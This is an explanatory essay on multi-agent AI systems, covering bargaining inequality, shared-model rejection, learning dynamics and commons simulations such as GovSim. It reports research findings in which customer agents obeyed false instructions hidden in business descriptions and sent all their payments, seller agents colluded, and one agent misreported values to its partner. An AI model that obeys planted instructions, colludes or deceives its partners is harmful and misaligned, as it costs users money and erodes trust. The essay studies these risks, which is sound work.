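Instructions also affected the split. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each agent explained 90% of the variation that came from the factors they controlled. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The two instructions are hardly comparable, because Liang and Xu changed the stated amount an agent would lose by waiting, which both agents knew, while an employee who asked for aggression mostly changed the agent's manner.

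Agents may also favour one business over another for reasons unrelated to its offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors. These agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most conditions they almost never chose the third. If the offers are identical, the customer loses nothing by taking the first one, but the business with the fastest agent makes nearly all the sales.

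Some customers' agents were also easier to deceive. When a business hid false instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. But Bansal and colleagues appear to have run each market with a single model, so their comparison shows which agents serve customers badly, but not how much a customer with a weak agent loses to one with a strong agent in the same market.

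### Winners who buy priority

An advantage lasts longer if each success makes the next more likely. Suppose two equally able agents enter the same 100 lottery draws. Each starts with one ticket, and the winner of each draw spends part of its prize on another ticket, which it keeps for every later draw. After the first draw, the winner holds two of the three tickets and has a two-thirds chance of winning the second.

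Each sequence of 100 draws in which the first agent wins k times has probability k!(100 − k)!/101!. There are 100!/(k!(100 − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k wins is 1/101 for every k, and a 95–5 split is as likely as an even one. The chance that either agent wins at least 75 prizes is about 51%, compared with less than one in a million if each draw were a fair coin flip.

The agents share 100 prizes in either case, so an observer cannot see the difference in the total. An observer also cannot tell from the results that the agents were equally able, and could easily mistake an early lucky draw for skill. An agent with a head start of two tickets to one can expect to win two-thirds of all the prizes, however long the lottery runs.

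Huang and colleagues tested a form of this feedback in another experiment. Three agents, A, B and C, needed the same graphics processor for a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 by completing it. If the low-priced hours ran out before an agent's second stage, that stage would cost $600, which the agent did not have.

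The agents queued in the order A, B, C, and each went to the back after finishing a stage. Only an agent that had just finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front, so early success gave agents influence over who succeeded next.

In four of six trials, A used its guarantee after its first stage, and it never chose B. It sometimes described C as an ally and sometimes said that it wanted to unsettle its rivals without hurting its own position. It saw no point in helping B, which was already next in line. C chose A in four trials.

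When guarantees were free, A and C tended to alternate until both had finished, and B failed. When each guarantee cost $80, A finished but had no reason to pay to help C a second time. The table compares these patterns with the outcomes expected under the rules if nobody used a guarantee.

| Condition | Order in the cheap hours | Stages finished by A, B, C | Cheap hours unused | Gini coefficient |
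|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Free guarantee | A, C, A, C | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| $80 guarantee | A, C, A | 2, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.44 |

The alliance was efficient in one sense, because it let two agents finish their jobs in exactly the 20 cheap hours, the most that could fit. Without it, all three agents would have finished their first stage, but none would have finished its job. B bore the whole loss, since it never got a turn.

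Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures when guarantees carried a fee, but the rules suggest that the fee did not help B. After A's second stage, B reached the front of the queue with only four cheap hours left. Its first stage needed six, and it could not afford the later price. C needed four hours but was stuck behind B. The researchers count a run as a monopolisation failure only if a subset of the agents uses all the cheap time. With the fee, four cheap hours go unused, so the outcome does not count as a failure even though B is no better off and C is worse off.

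The experiment is small, and its rules encourage an alliance. Still, it shows that a fee meant to discourage favouritism can leave the excluded agent no better off. A fee is also a poor filter if only previous winners can pay it.

Outside the laboratory, priority may take the form of data or faster service. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a large firm trains better agents on its own data, attracts more users with them, and collects more data. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents for well-resourced users repeatedly taking scarce appointment slots. Both accounts are hypothetical, and neither measures how strong the feedback is.

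### Refused everywhere

People can also be excluded without competing against a better agent. If every decision-maker uses the same model, the same people may get bad outcomes from all of them, which researchers call outcome homogenization.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five employers, and each employer rejects 30% of them. If the rejections are independent, the chance of being rejected by all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so two or three people get no offer. If all five employers use one model that gives each applicant the same result everywhere, 300 people get no offer. The employers make 3,500 offers in both cases, but with the shared model fewer people receive them. This effect is separate from the welfare loss that monoculture can cause.

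Repeated rejection is sometimes correct, because some applicants cannot do the job. The harm is greatest for capable applicants whom the model misclassifies, because they face the same error at every employer.

*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures homogenization by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if decisions were independent. In the example with one shared model, the ratio is 0.3/0.00243, or about 123.

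The ratio can also be high when employers share nothing. Suppose a fifth of applicants are weak, and each employer independently rejects 90% of them and 15% of the others. Each employer still rejects 30% of applicants overall, but every employer rejects about 11.8% of them, and the ratio is about 49. A researcher must therefore account for differences between applicants before attributing a high ratio to a shared model. Jo and colleagues found the same problem with shared errors on tests.

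Bommasani and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing models trained on shared data with models trained on separate data. Sharing data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad outcomes, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. Comparing groups can therefore miss much of the harm. However, the test used standard research datasets, not decisions by real employers or lenders.

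In a more recent study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues (2025) also had language models screen résumés. The models' judgements were correlated on this task too, and a simulation of hiring based on them produced much the same results as the theory of monoculture predicts. But the simulation relied on assumptions about how firms would use the models' ratings, and real recruiters also interview people, receive referrals and change their minds.

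A lawsuit in the United States raises the same concern about Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025, a federal judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Repeated rejection could result from a shared fault in the software, but also from many employers wanting similar things.

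Homogenization in lending is harder to measure. A lender knows whom it refused, but not how other lenders treated the same person. American credit reports list many of a person's applications but don't record which ones lenders turned down. Without records that link the same applicants across lenders, researchers can't tell from a group's low approval rate whether its members are refused by every lender or approved by some. Lenders have also relied on common credit scores for decades, so a study would have to separate the effect of newer models from the effect of those scores.

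### Whether agents could narrow the gap

People already differ in how well they negotiate, and many never try. An agent could give a shy buyer the same skill as a confident one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that unequal agents are a concern but leaves open whether they are worse than existing inequalities. Its main example of a possible gain is that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users.

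Sharp and colleagues say agents could also help people with less money or expertise. An agent could compare prices, expose misleading offers or fill in the forms for a public benefit that its user would otherwise miss. As prices fall, a basic agent might become good enough for most of this work, even if richer users still had better ones.

Sharp and colleagues cite several studies that offer some support, in which less experienced staff became more productive with AI tools at work. But those workers used the tools themselves, and the benefit may not carry over to agents that do the whole job. It may also matter less when two agents bargain over a fixed sum, because a better price for one user is then a worse price for the other.

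*Project Deal* gives indirect evidence for the hopeful view. If people who ask for gentle bargaining get much the same prices as those who ask for aggressive bargaining, agents may be removing differences in temperament that would affect prices in face-to-face haggling. But Liang and Xu describe a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote instructions for the same model, and the agents' results reproduced and amplified the differences between those people. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two findings.

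In simulated haggling by Zhu and colleagues, even GPT-3.5, the weakest buyer by average discount, got 3% off the retail price when facing a strong seller. A shopper who would otherwise have paid full price would save money by using it, but would still pay more than a neighbour with a better agent. That saving could disappear if shops raised their list prices because they expected every customer's agent to haggle.

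The gap might also shrink while disadvantaging different people. Suppose good negotiators now get 60% of the gains from a deal and poor ones get 40%. If everyone used agents, people with premium agents might get 52% and people with basic ones 48%. The gap would fall from 20 points to 4, but it would depend on wealth instead of negotiating skill. A good negotiator who could afford only a basic agent would drop from 60% to 48%.

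Testing this would require comparing what the same people achieve with agents and on their own. Neither *Project Deal* nor the simulated haggling included people bargaining for themselves, so both measure the gap between agents but don't show whether it is larger than the gap between people bargaining without them. Liang and Xu cite one direct comparison, by Kirshner and colleagues (2026), in which agents were more inclined than people to reach agreement. This raised efficiency but may also have increased inequality.

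## Whether learning agents reach the harmful equilibrium

Agents at an equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but most agents never calculate where the equilibria are. They try actions, see what they earn and adjust. They may settle at the harmful equilibrium or a better one, or they may never stop changing their actions.

### Learning without regret

Game theorists often judge a learning agent by its average regret. This is how much more the agent would have earned per round if it had played the same action in every round, choosing the best one in hindsight and taking the other agents' past choices as given. A no-regret algorithm brings average regret towards zero whatever the other agents do. Simple algorithms achieve this by playing an action more often the better it would have done so far.

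In the prisoner's dilemma, no-regret agents always end up at the harmful equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating in any round. An agent that cooperates in 10% of rounds therefore has an average regret of at least 0.1, and its regret can approach zero only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates does too. But regret is calculated as if an agent's choice had no effect on what the others do later. An agent that expects its rival to retaliate against defection may do better by cooperating, and pricing programs can keep prices high in this way.

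In other games, agents can have no regret and still never settle. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example with four agents and six resources, numbered 0 to 5. Each agent's cost in a round is the number of agents on its resource, including itself. The agents are in equilibrium when each has a resource to itself, at a cost of 1 each. Suppose instead that in every round they use only the three even-numbered resources or only the three odd-numbered ones, with two agents sharing a resource and two alone, and that they rotate through all such arrangements. Each agent's average cost is then 1.5. Its average would also have been 1.5 if it had stayed on any one resource throughout, so it has no regret, and the rotation can continue forever at a total cost of 6 per round instead of 4.

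Roughgarden's smoothness argument limits how bad such play can get. Let C(s) be the agents' total cost in outcome s, and let s* be the best outcome. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every pair of outcomes satisfies

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched to its part in s*. For an equilibrium s, with μ below 1, the proof takes three lines:

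1. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ).
2. By smoothness, C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).
3. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)]C(s*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

Only the first line relies on equilibrium, and it compares each agent's choice with one fixed alternative, sᵢ*. An agent without regret has done at least as well on average as it would have with sᵢ*. The inequality therefore holds on average over many rounds, so the bound also applies to agents whose choices never settle.

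Road networks with linear delays and a limited number of drivers are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the bound is 5/2. The earlier bound of 4/3 applies when there are so many drivers that no single driver affects the delay. The six-resource game belongs to the class with the 5/2 bound, and its ratio of 1.5 is well below it. A slightly weaker bound holds when learning is imperfect. If each driver's delay is at most 10% above that of its best alternative, the total delay is at most 2.9 times the minimum.

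Some price-of-anarchy bounds do not extend to learning agents. When a limited number of drivers choose among parallel roads with linear delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in equilibria without randomising, but it can be higher when drivers randomise. A smoothness proof would cover both cases, so none can give 4/3 for these roads. The smoothness argument also fails in many games where agents pay to build links in a network, because an agent who switches alone to its part of the best plan can leave the network disconnected, at infinite cost. Even a bound that does extend to learning agents can allow large losses. In the commons game with 100 users, the equilibrium keeps 4% of the attainable value, so no proof can guarantee more than that for learners who settle there.

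### Agents that never settle

Learning agents are more likely to settle in some games than in others. Galla and Farmer (2011) studied which games these are in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They generated two-player games with 50 actions per player and random payoffs, and chose how strongly the two players' payoffs were correlated. Each player keeps a score for every action. In each round, it multiplies the old score by 1 − α and adds the action's expected payoff against the other player's current mix of actions. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A small α gives the player a long memory, and a large β makes it respond strongly to differences in score.

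*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the analysis to larger groups and described the overall pattern. The table shows how two players typically behave.

| Payoff correlation | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Settle at a single point | Chaos |
| Near zero | Settle at a single point | Cycles or chaos |
| Positive | Settle at a single point | Settle at one of many points |

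When players' payoffs are negatively correlated, the chaotic region grows as the correlation rises from −1 towards zero. Two players with exactly opposed payoffs become chaotic only in the limit of very long memory. With more players, learning settles at a single point less often, and with very many players the region where it settles seems to vanish.

Players with short memories settle partly because they hardly learn. Once the scores stop changing, each equals the action's payoff divided by α, so an action with a payoff 1 higher is e^(β/α) times as likely. Galla and Farmer used a β of 0.01. Without any memory (α = 1), a player picks the better action only 1% more often than the other, while with α = 0.001 it picks it about 22,000 times as often. Players with short memories can therefore settle far from any Nash equilibrium.

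These results limit what an equilibrium calculation can predict. If payoffs are positively correlated and memories are long, the players settle, but where they settle depends partly on where they start. For example, two hunters who both start out hunting hares may keep doing so. If play is chaotic, payoffs swing widely in bursts, so a forecast based on the equilibrium may be wrong in any given period. Chaos does not necessarily lower average welfare, because the total payoff in a zero-sum game never changes, and the bound for smooth games still holds if the players have little regret.

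The payoff correlation describes typical games of a given size, but a particular game can behave quite differently. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) looked for cycles in which each player keeps switching to its best reply to the other's last move. Only 2.7% of random games with ten actions and a correlation of −0.7 had no such cycle. The prisoner's dilemma has almost the same correlation, −0.69, but no cycle, because defection is always the best reply.

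Pangallo and colleagues found that these cycles predicted fairly well how often six learning algorithms failed to settle. They also found that cycles become more common as payoffs become more opposed, which seems to conflict with Galla and Farmer's finding that learning settles most easily in nearly zero-sum games. The difference may come partly from how strongly players react, since players who make best replies switch completely, while Galla and Farmer's players adjust gradually. Both studies drew their games at random, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether designed games, such as auctions and road networks, have fewer cycles.

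### Learning in shared environments

In these models, agents choose from a list of actions with fixed payoffs. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour that agents must learn. In their game Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from play. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, but they cooperated more in Wolfpack, a hunting game where cooperation was harder to learn than hunting alone.

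Julien Perolat and colleagues applied the approach to a common-pool resource the same year. Their agents harvested apples that grew back faster when more apples remained nearby. At first the agents harvested too poorly to do much damage. As they improved, they stripped the patches bare. Later they learned to drive one another away with the beam, which let the apples recover but could leave some agents with much less than others.

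Willis and colleagues used a related environment, Commons Harvest, to study the effect of group size. Each apple gives the agent that picks it a reward of 1, and a patch never recovers once it is empty. They first trained one agent alone, then added others one at a time, each learning from its own reward. Groups of two to four agents kept good outcomes in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and the total reward collapsed.

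In the simple commons game, the share of attainable value that the users keep falls gradually, from 64% with four users to 56% with five. The drop is more abrupt in Commons Harvest, probably because an empty patch never regrows. But the groups of five had also trained more than the groups of four, so some of the collapse may reflect extra practice at harvesting rather than the number of agents.

Willis and colleagues then estimated the self-interest level by making the agents share more of their rewards, step by step, until the group reached the best result it achieved at any level of sharing.

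| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because it is not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, the average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and shared the rest, and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent values an apple it picks about two and a half times as much as one another agent picks. The agents did not need to share equally, which would have meant each keeping a seventh. These agents had already learned to be selfish. Agents that had previously trained only on their own learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more, so the amount of sharing a group needs depends partly on its agents' earlier training.

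In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. Without shared rewards, three agents cleaned until apples appeared and then left to pick them. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and received a share of the reward from the apples the others picked.

In Externality Mushrooms, agents settled on a poor outcome that was not a Nash equilibrium. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 split among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent gains in the long run when the others find green ones, so even a selfish agent should eat green. Agents that trained together from the start missed this and ate almost only red ones, although each could have got more reward by switching to green. Sharing rewards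 did not improve welfare in this environment.

### Two foragers and a distant reward

Agents that improve in small steps can get stuck in the same way. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) model two foragers on a line. One end has a known reward worth 1 per step, the other end has an undiscovered reward worth more, and the places between have no reward. Foragers in the same place split the reward. Each forager has a fixed exploration rate, the probability that it moves randomly instead of heading for the best reward it has found.

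In one example, the distant reward is worth 2.1 and is four steps away. Three kinds of outcome are stable in this case if the foragers change their exploration rates only slightly at a time.

| Outcome | Joint payoff | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| One explores, one stays | 11,082 | Yes |
| Both explore | 9,357 | Yes |
| Both stay | 5,000 | No |

From 83% of starting points, both foragers ended up exploring, even though this earns only 84% as much as dividing the work, which would benefit each of them. When both stay, a forager could gain by exploring a lot, but exploring a little is worse than not exploring, so a forager that tries only small changes never discovers this gain.

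Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the analysis for many distances and rewards. Of the cases where exploration by both agents was stable under small changes, it was a harmful Nash equilibrium in 5.7%. In another 40.6%, it was worse than some other stable outcome but was not a Nash equilibrium. Checking only the Nash equilibria would therefore have missed most of the poor outcomes that these learners can reach.

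In the example, the problem disappears if a forager signals when it has found the distant reward, because the other can then stop exploring and keep the nearby reward to itself. The only remaining equilibrium has a joint payoff of 11,362, more than any outcome without the signal. Signals helped less where the better outcome would leave one forager worse off. Among dilemmas in which both foragers explored too much, signalling removed 45% to 100% of those where both would gain, depending on how far ahead they looked, but only 8% to 29% of the others.

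### Language models at the lake

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed during a simulation, but the agent can adapt to what it reads about earlier rounds. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether such agents can preserve a commons. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes, and the simulation lasts at most 12 months. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely.

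The models tested have all long been superseded, and even the best kept the resource from collapsing in less than 54% of runs. Without communication, the agents overused it by 22%. Telling them what would happen if everyone took a given amount extended survival by four months on average, which suggests that many agents had not foreseen the consequences of their catch.

Small errors have large effects in the simulation. If the agents take 51 tonnes a month instead of 50, the stock falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38 tonnes, and the lake is empty in the sixth month. A low survival rate can therefore result from slight overfishing that nobody corrects, as well as from agents taking as much as they can.

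Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models released in 2025 or 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a successor to GovSim. None is among the most capable models now available. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and leaves the game for good if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each row of the table covers 40 runs.

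| Fish supply | Agents' powers | 12 rounds, nobody starved | 12 rounds, at least one agent left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | No laws | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Ample | Laws | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Barely enough | No laws | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Barely enough | Laws | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| Too little | No laws | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Too little | Laws | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Too little | Laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% |

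The first row is the most relevant to whether agents reach a harmful outcome they could have avoided. The lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35, yet in almost half the runs somebody starved or the lake collapsed. Laws seemed to help, but the evidence is weak after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. The results also don't show that newer models do better than those of 2024, because Rehm changed the rules and the measure of success.

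### Whether reasoning helps

In Rehm's harshest setting, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. But a run counts as a success if nobody starves, even if the agents have voted to expel members, and they had done so in all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning. Giving the agents a treasury of 100 units instead also produced eleven successes, and all five members remained in ten of those runs.

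Other experiments found that reasoning makes models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round game in groups of four. Each player could keep its money or contribute it to a fund that doubled the contributions and divided them equally. The model contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, and far less often when it reasoned step by step. Asking it to reflect on its answer cut cooperation by 57.7%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game where players could also enforce norms, and found that conventional models cooperated about as well as people do, while reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation.

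The games themselves may explain the difference. In the one-round game, a player gets back only half of what it contributes, so keeping the money is strictly dominant, and a model that works this out moves towards the harmful equilibrium. In a lake where the fish stock regrows, a greedy agent may destroy its own future catch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their catches, and better reasoning should reduce such failures. Leibo's results also fit this explanation, since larger networks made agents more aggressive where aggression was rewarded and more cooperative where cooperation was hard to learn.

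If this explanation is right, more capable models will accidentally overfish less often and exploit a true social dilemma more reliably. The evidence for it is indirect, because the experiments used different models as well as different games. A better test would run the same models, with and without extended reasoning, on two games that differ only in whether restraint serves an agent's own interest.

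### From simulated lakes to deployed agents

GovSim agents know much more about their dilemma than a deployed agent usually would. They can see how much of the resource is left and what the others took, whereas a web crawler gets no such information about the server it is slowing down. Many versions also let the agents negotiate. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that prompts with the hint about everyone taking the same amount also give the agents the sustainable limit. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves out both the discussion and the hint, because the hint would supply reasoning that the agents are supposed to do themselves. Models' training data also includes many accounts of overfishing, so they may recognise the scenario and show restraint more readily than they would in an unfamiliar setting.

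The wording of the prompt can matter more than the payoffs. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake with too few fish. They voted for their own removal 91% of the time when the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it included one telling them to act in their own interest. An experiment with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do under different instructions.

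Short simulations leave out slow damage. In GovSim, overfishing reduces the stock noticeably within a month or two, while the crews in the earlier fishery example had a steady catch for ten years before the stock fell past recovery. Twelve rounds also give agents little time to build trust or learn to exploit it. If the agents know which round is last, they have no reason to leave any fish after it, but few deployed systems have a known final day.

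Using copies of one model also hides the danger of mixing restrained models with less restrained ones, because copies tend to make similar choices and a restrained model mostly meets other restrained agents. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a good reason for using copies, which is that differences in ability could otherwise explain the results. But suppose four agents each take 10 tonnes a month and a fifth, running on another company's model, takes 20. The stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. GovSim also gives every agent the same rights, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a version in which one agent may seize whatever remains in the pool.

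Comparisons within a simulation, such as between the same agents with and without communication, are therefore more informative than the survival rates themselves. But these comparisons hold the agents fixed, whereas companies can change the agents they deploy. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever prompt or model earns it the most is itself a learner, and it could move towards the selfish choice even if its first model was inclined to cooperate. El and Zou's training on winning sales pitches is a small example of such selection. Simulations with fixed prompts cannot show how common this selection is, so researchers would need records of how companies change their agents after seeing the results.

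## Changing the rules instead of the agents

If a company keeps whichever agent earns it the most, restraint that costs the company money may be lost in the next update. A change in the rules can last longer because it alters what the agents earn. But someone has to write and enforce the rules, so designers usually try instructions and training first.

### Telling agents to behave

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion is often not enough when the environment doesn't enforce those instructions. Their results support this less directly than the wording suggests. The seller agents colluded in 4 of 15 runs, but no prompt had forbidden collusion, so those runs can't show that forbidding it would fail.

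In the experiment that came closest to testing a warning, three agents divided up a project with three steps, each with its own reward and required time. The project succeeded only if every step had exactly one agent within five rounds. All the prompts told the agents to consider the system's interest. Some also warned that the system would fail if a step remained unassigned.

| Prompt and pay | Projects that failed |
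|---|---|
| No warning, moderate pay gaps | 3 of 6 |
| Warning, moderate pay gaps | 1 of 6 |
| Warning, one or two very badly paid steps | 5 of 6 |

The warning may have helped, although chance alone would produce at least that much improvement about one time in four. It clearly wasn't enough once some steps paid a fifth or less of the best rate. The agents knew the project would fail, but each waited for another to take the low-paying step. Paying more for that step would remove the reason to wait.

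An agent can also do harm while following its instructions. In another experiment, one agent knew the value of every cell on a grid and reported some of the values to a partner, who chose a cell first. Their prompts told both agents to put the team's score first and their own second. The informed agent misreported 72 of 128 values. In the example that Huang and colleagues print in full, the pair collected the highest total available, 12 points over four rounds, but the informed agent took 8 of them. This result is consistent with the order of priorities it was given. If the partner could check the values, the informed agent would no longer gain by misreporting them.

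*Institutional AI* makes a cleaner comparison, using a simulated Cournot market in which agents face either no governance, a written constitution that forbids collusion but carries no penalties, or a system of sanctions. Only the sanctions change what an agent earns by colluding. Agents under sanctions receive a notice every round with their status (such as "under review" or "penalised"), the penalties, and advice on how to recover.

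### Training agents to cooperate

Training could make restraint more reliable than a prompt does. Hammond and colleagues list cooperative dispositions and agents that learn to reward one another among the research directions for reducing conflict. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained agents to account for how their choices would change what the other agent learned. These agents learned to reciprocate cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while ordinary learners defected. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a small language model with rewards for moral conduct in the same game, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. A disposition that generalises could help in situations that rule-makers didn't foresee or can't monitor.

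Mixed populations are the main difficulty. Suppose ten users share the resource in the commons game, where a user that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − X) and X is the total taken. The group earns the most when the total is one half, or 0.05 each. If five users have learned to take only 0.05 and the other five maximize their own earnings, the selfish users take 0.125 each. The group then earns 44% of the maximum, compared with 33% if all ten are selfish. But each restrained user earns 0.006, less than the 0.008 it would earn if all ten were selfish, while each selfish user earns 0.016. The principals of the restrained agents would have a reason to replace them, unless a rule bound everyone.

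### Removing an option

The simplest rule change is a ban. In the game where two firms choose their bargaining agents, banning firm 2's market-price tool would raise the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But firm 2's own payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would oppose the ban. If firm 1 paid it 0.10 to accept the ban, both firms would be better off than without the ban.

Banning the wrong option can do harm. Suppose the platform noticed that both firms would prefer expensive models without the tool, and banned the cheap models. Firm 2 would then combine its expensive model with the tool, which earns it 4.64 instead of 4.23, and the total would fall to 7.46. Madmon and Tennenholtz also point out that a platform can ban only what it controls, and that banning a legitimate tool may hold back innovation or encourage firms to evade the ban.

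They describe a ban as the extreme case of a charge. Here a small charge is enough, because firm 2 gains only 0.05 from the tool when both firms use cheap models. If the fee were 0.06, firm 2 would switch the tool off, and nobody would pay the fee.

A promised payment that is never made can also select one of several equilibria. When the firms must match communication formats, firm 1 prefers free-form language and firm 2 prefers structured messages. Madmon and Tennenholtz suppose that a mediator promises firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses free-form language and firm 2 doesn't. Free-form language then earns firm 1 more whatever firm 2 does (5 against −2 if firm 2 also uses it, 4 against 3 if firm 2 doesn't), so firm 2 does best to match it and the mediator pays nothing. The firms must still believe that the mediator could pay. The mediator also decides which firm gets 5 and which gets 3 by choosing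 which one to promise the bonus.

### Charging for the harm

In the commons, each user ignores the losses it causes the others, and a charge can make it pay for them. With a charge of t per unit, agent i earns xᵢ(1 − X) − txᵢ. Its best choice satisfies xᵢ = 1 − X − t, so n identical agents take (1 − t)/(n + 1) each. Their total equals one half when

t = (n − 1)/(2n).

At the best total, this is exactly what one more unit costs the other users. With ten users, the charge is 0.45.

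The charge restores the best total, but it can leave the users poorer than before. If the authority keeps the money, they pay 0.225 of the 0.25 they produce. Refunding the money equally solves this, but the charge must then be slightly higher because each user gets back a share of its own payments. With the refund, the charge should be 0.5 for any number of users.

| Rule for ten users | Total taken | Users' joint payoff | Authority keeps |
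|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Charge of 0.45, no refund | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Charge of 0.50, equal refund | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.05 each | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

To set the charge, the authority must know how much the resource is worth to its users. Misjudging how many users there are does little harm. A charge of 0.40, which would be right for five users, still secures 99% of the attainable value with ten. But if each unit is worth only half what the authority believes, a charge of 0.45 cuts use to 9% of the resource. Users and authority together then get 33% of the attainable value, no more than with no charge. Refunds also give a principal a reason to register extra agents, so the authority must know which principal each agent belongs to.

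A toll in Pigou's two-road example raises the same problem with revenue. A toll worth half an hour on the variable road moves half the drivers to the slow one and cuts average travel time from 60 to 45 minutes. But drivers on the variable road now spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour, so nobody is better off until someone spends or returns the revenue.

Stockholm provides some of the best field evidence on road charges. In January 2006, the city began a trial in which drivers paid up to 20 kronor (about €2) to cross a ring around the centre, and traffic across it fell by about a fifth. Most of the traffic returned when the trial ended that summer, then fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. This pattern is hard to explain by anything but the charge. *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (Eliasson et al., 2009) reports that queuing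 times on roads into the centre fell by about a third in the morning peak and half in the afternoon. Delays fell by more than traffic because they rise steeply as a road fills up.

Charges can also work on computer networks, as the Base blockchain's minimum fee suggests. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began testing a system in 2025 that lets sites charge crawlers for access. The system can only charge crawlers it recognises, so a crawler that passes for an ordinary browser pays nothing.

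Charging contestants for their effort can turn some of the waste in a contest into revenue, though it doesn't reduce their total spending. Two contestants competing for a £100 prize in a Tullock contest spend £50 between them. If they must also pay a £1 fee for every £1 of effort, they still spend £50, but £25 of it is fees that someone else can use.

### Caps and priority

Limiting each user to 0.05 achieves the best total in the commons without any payments. Each user would prefer to take 0.275 when the others keep to the limit, so each takes the full 0.05. Equal limits work less well when users' needs differ, because some users get more than they can use and others too little. Letting users trade their allowances deals with this, and many fisheries allow such trade in shares of the permitted catch.

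*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) studied more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, fisheries with tradable catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Governments may have introduced the shares in fisheries that were already better managed, so the shares may account for only part of the difference. Catch shares also give their first owners an asset that later entrants have to buy.

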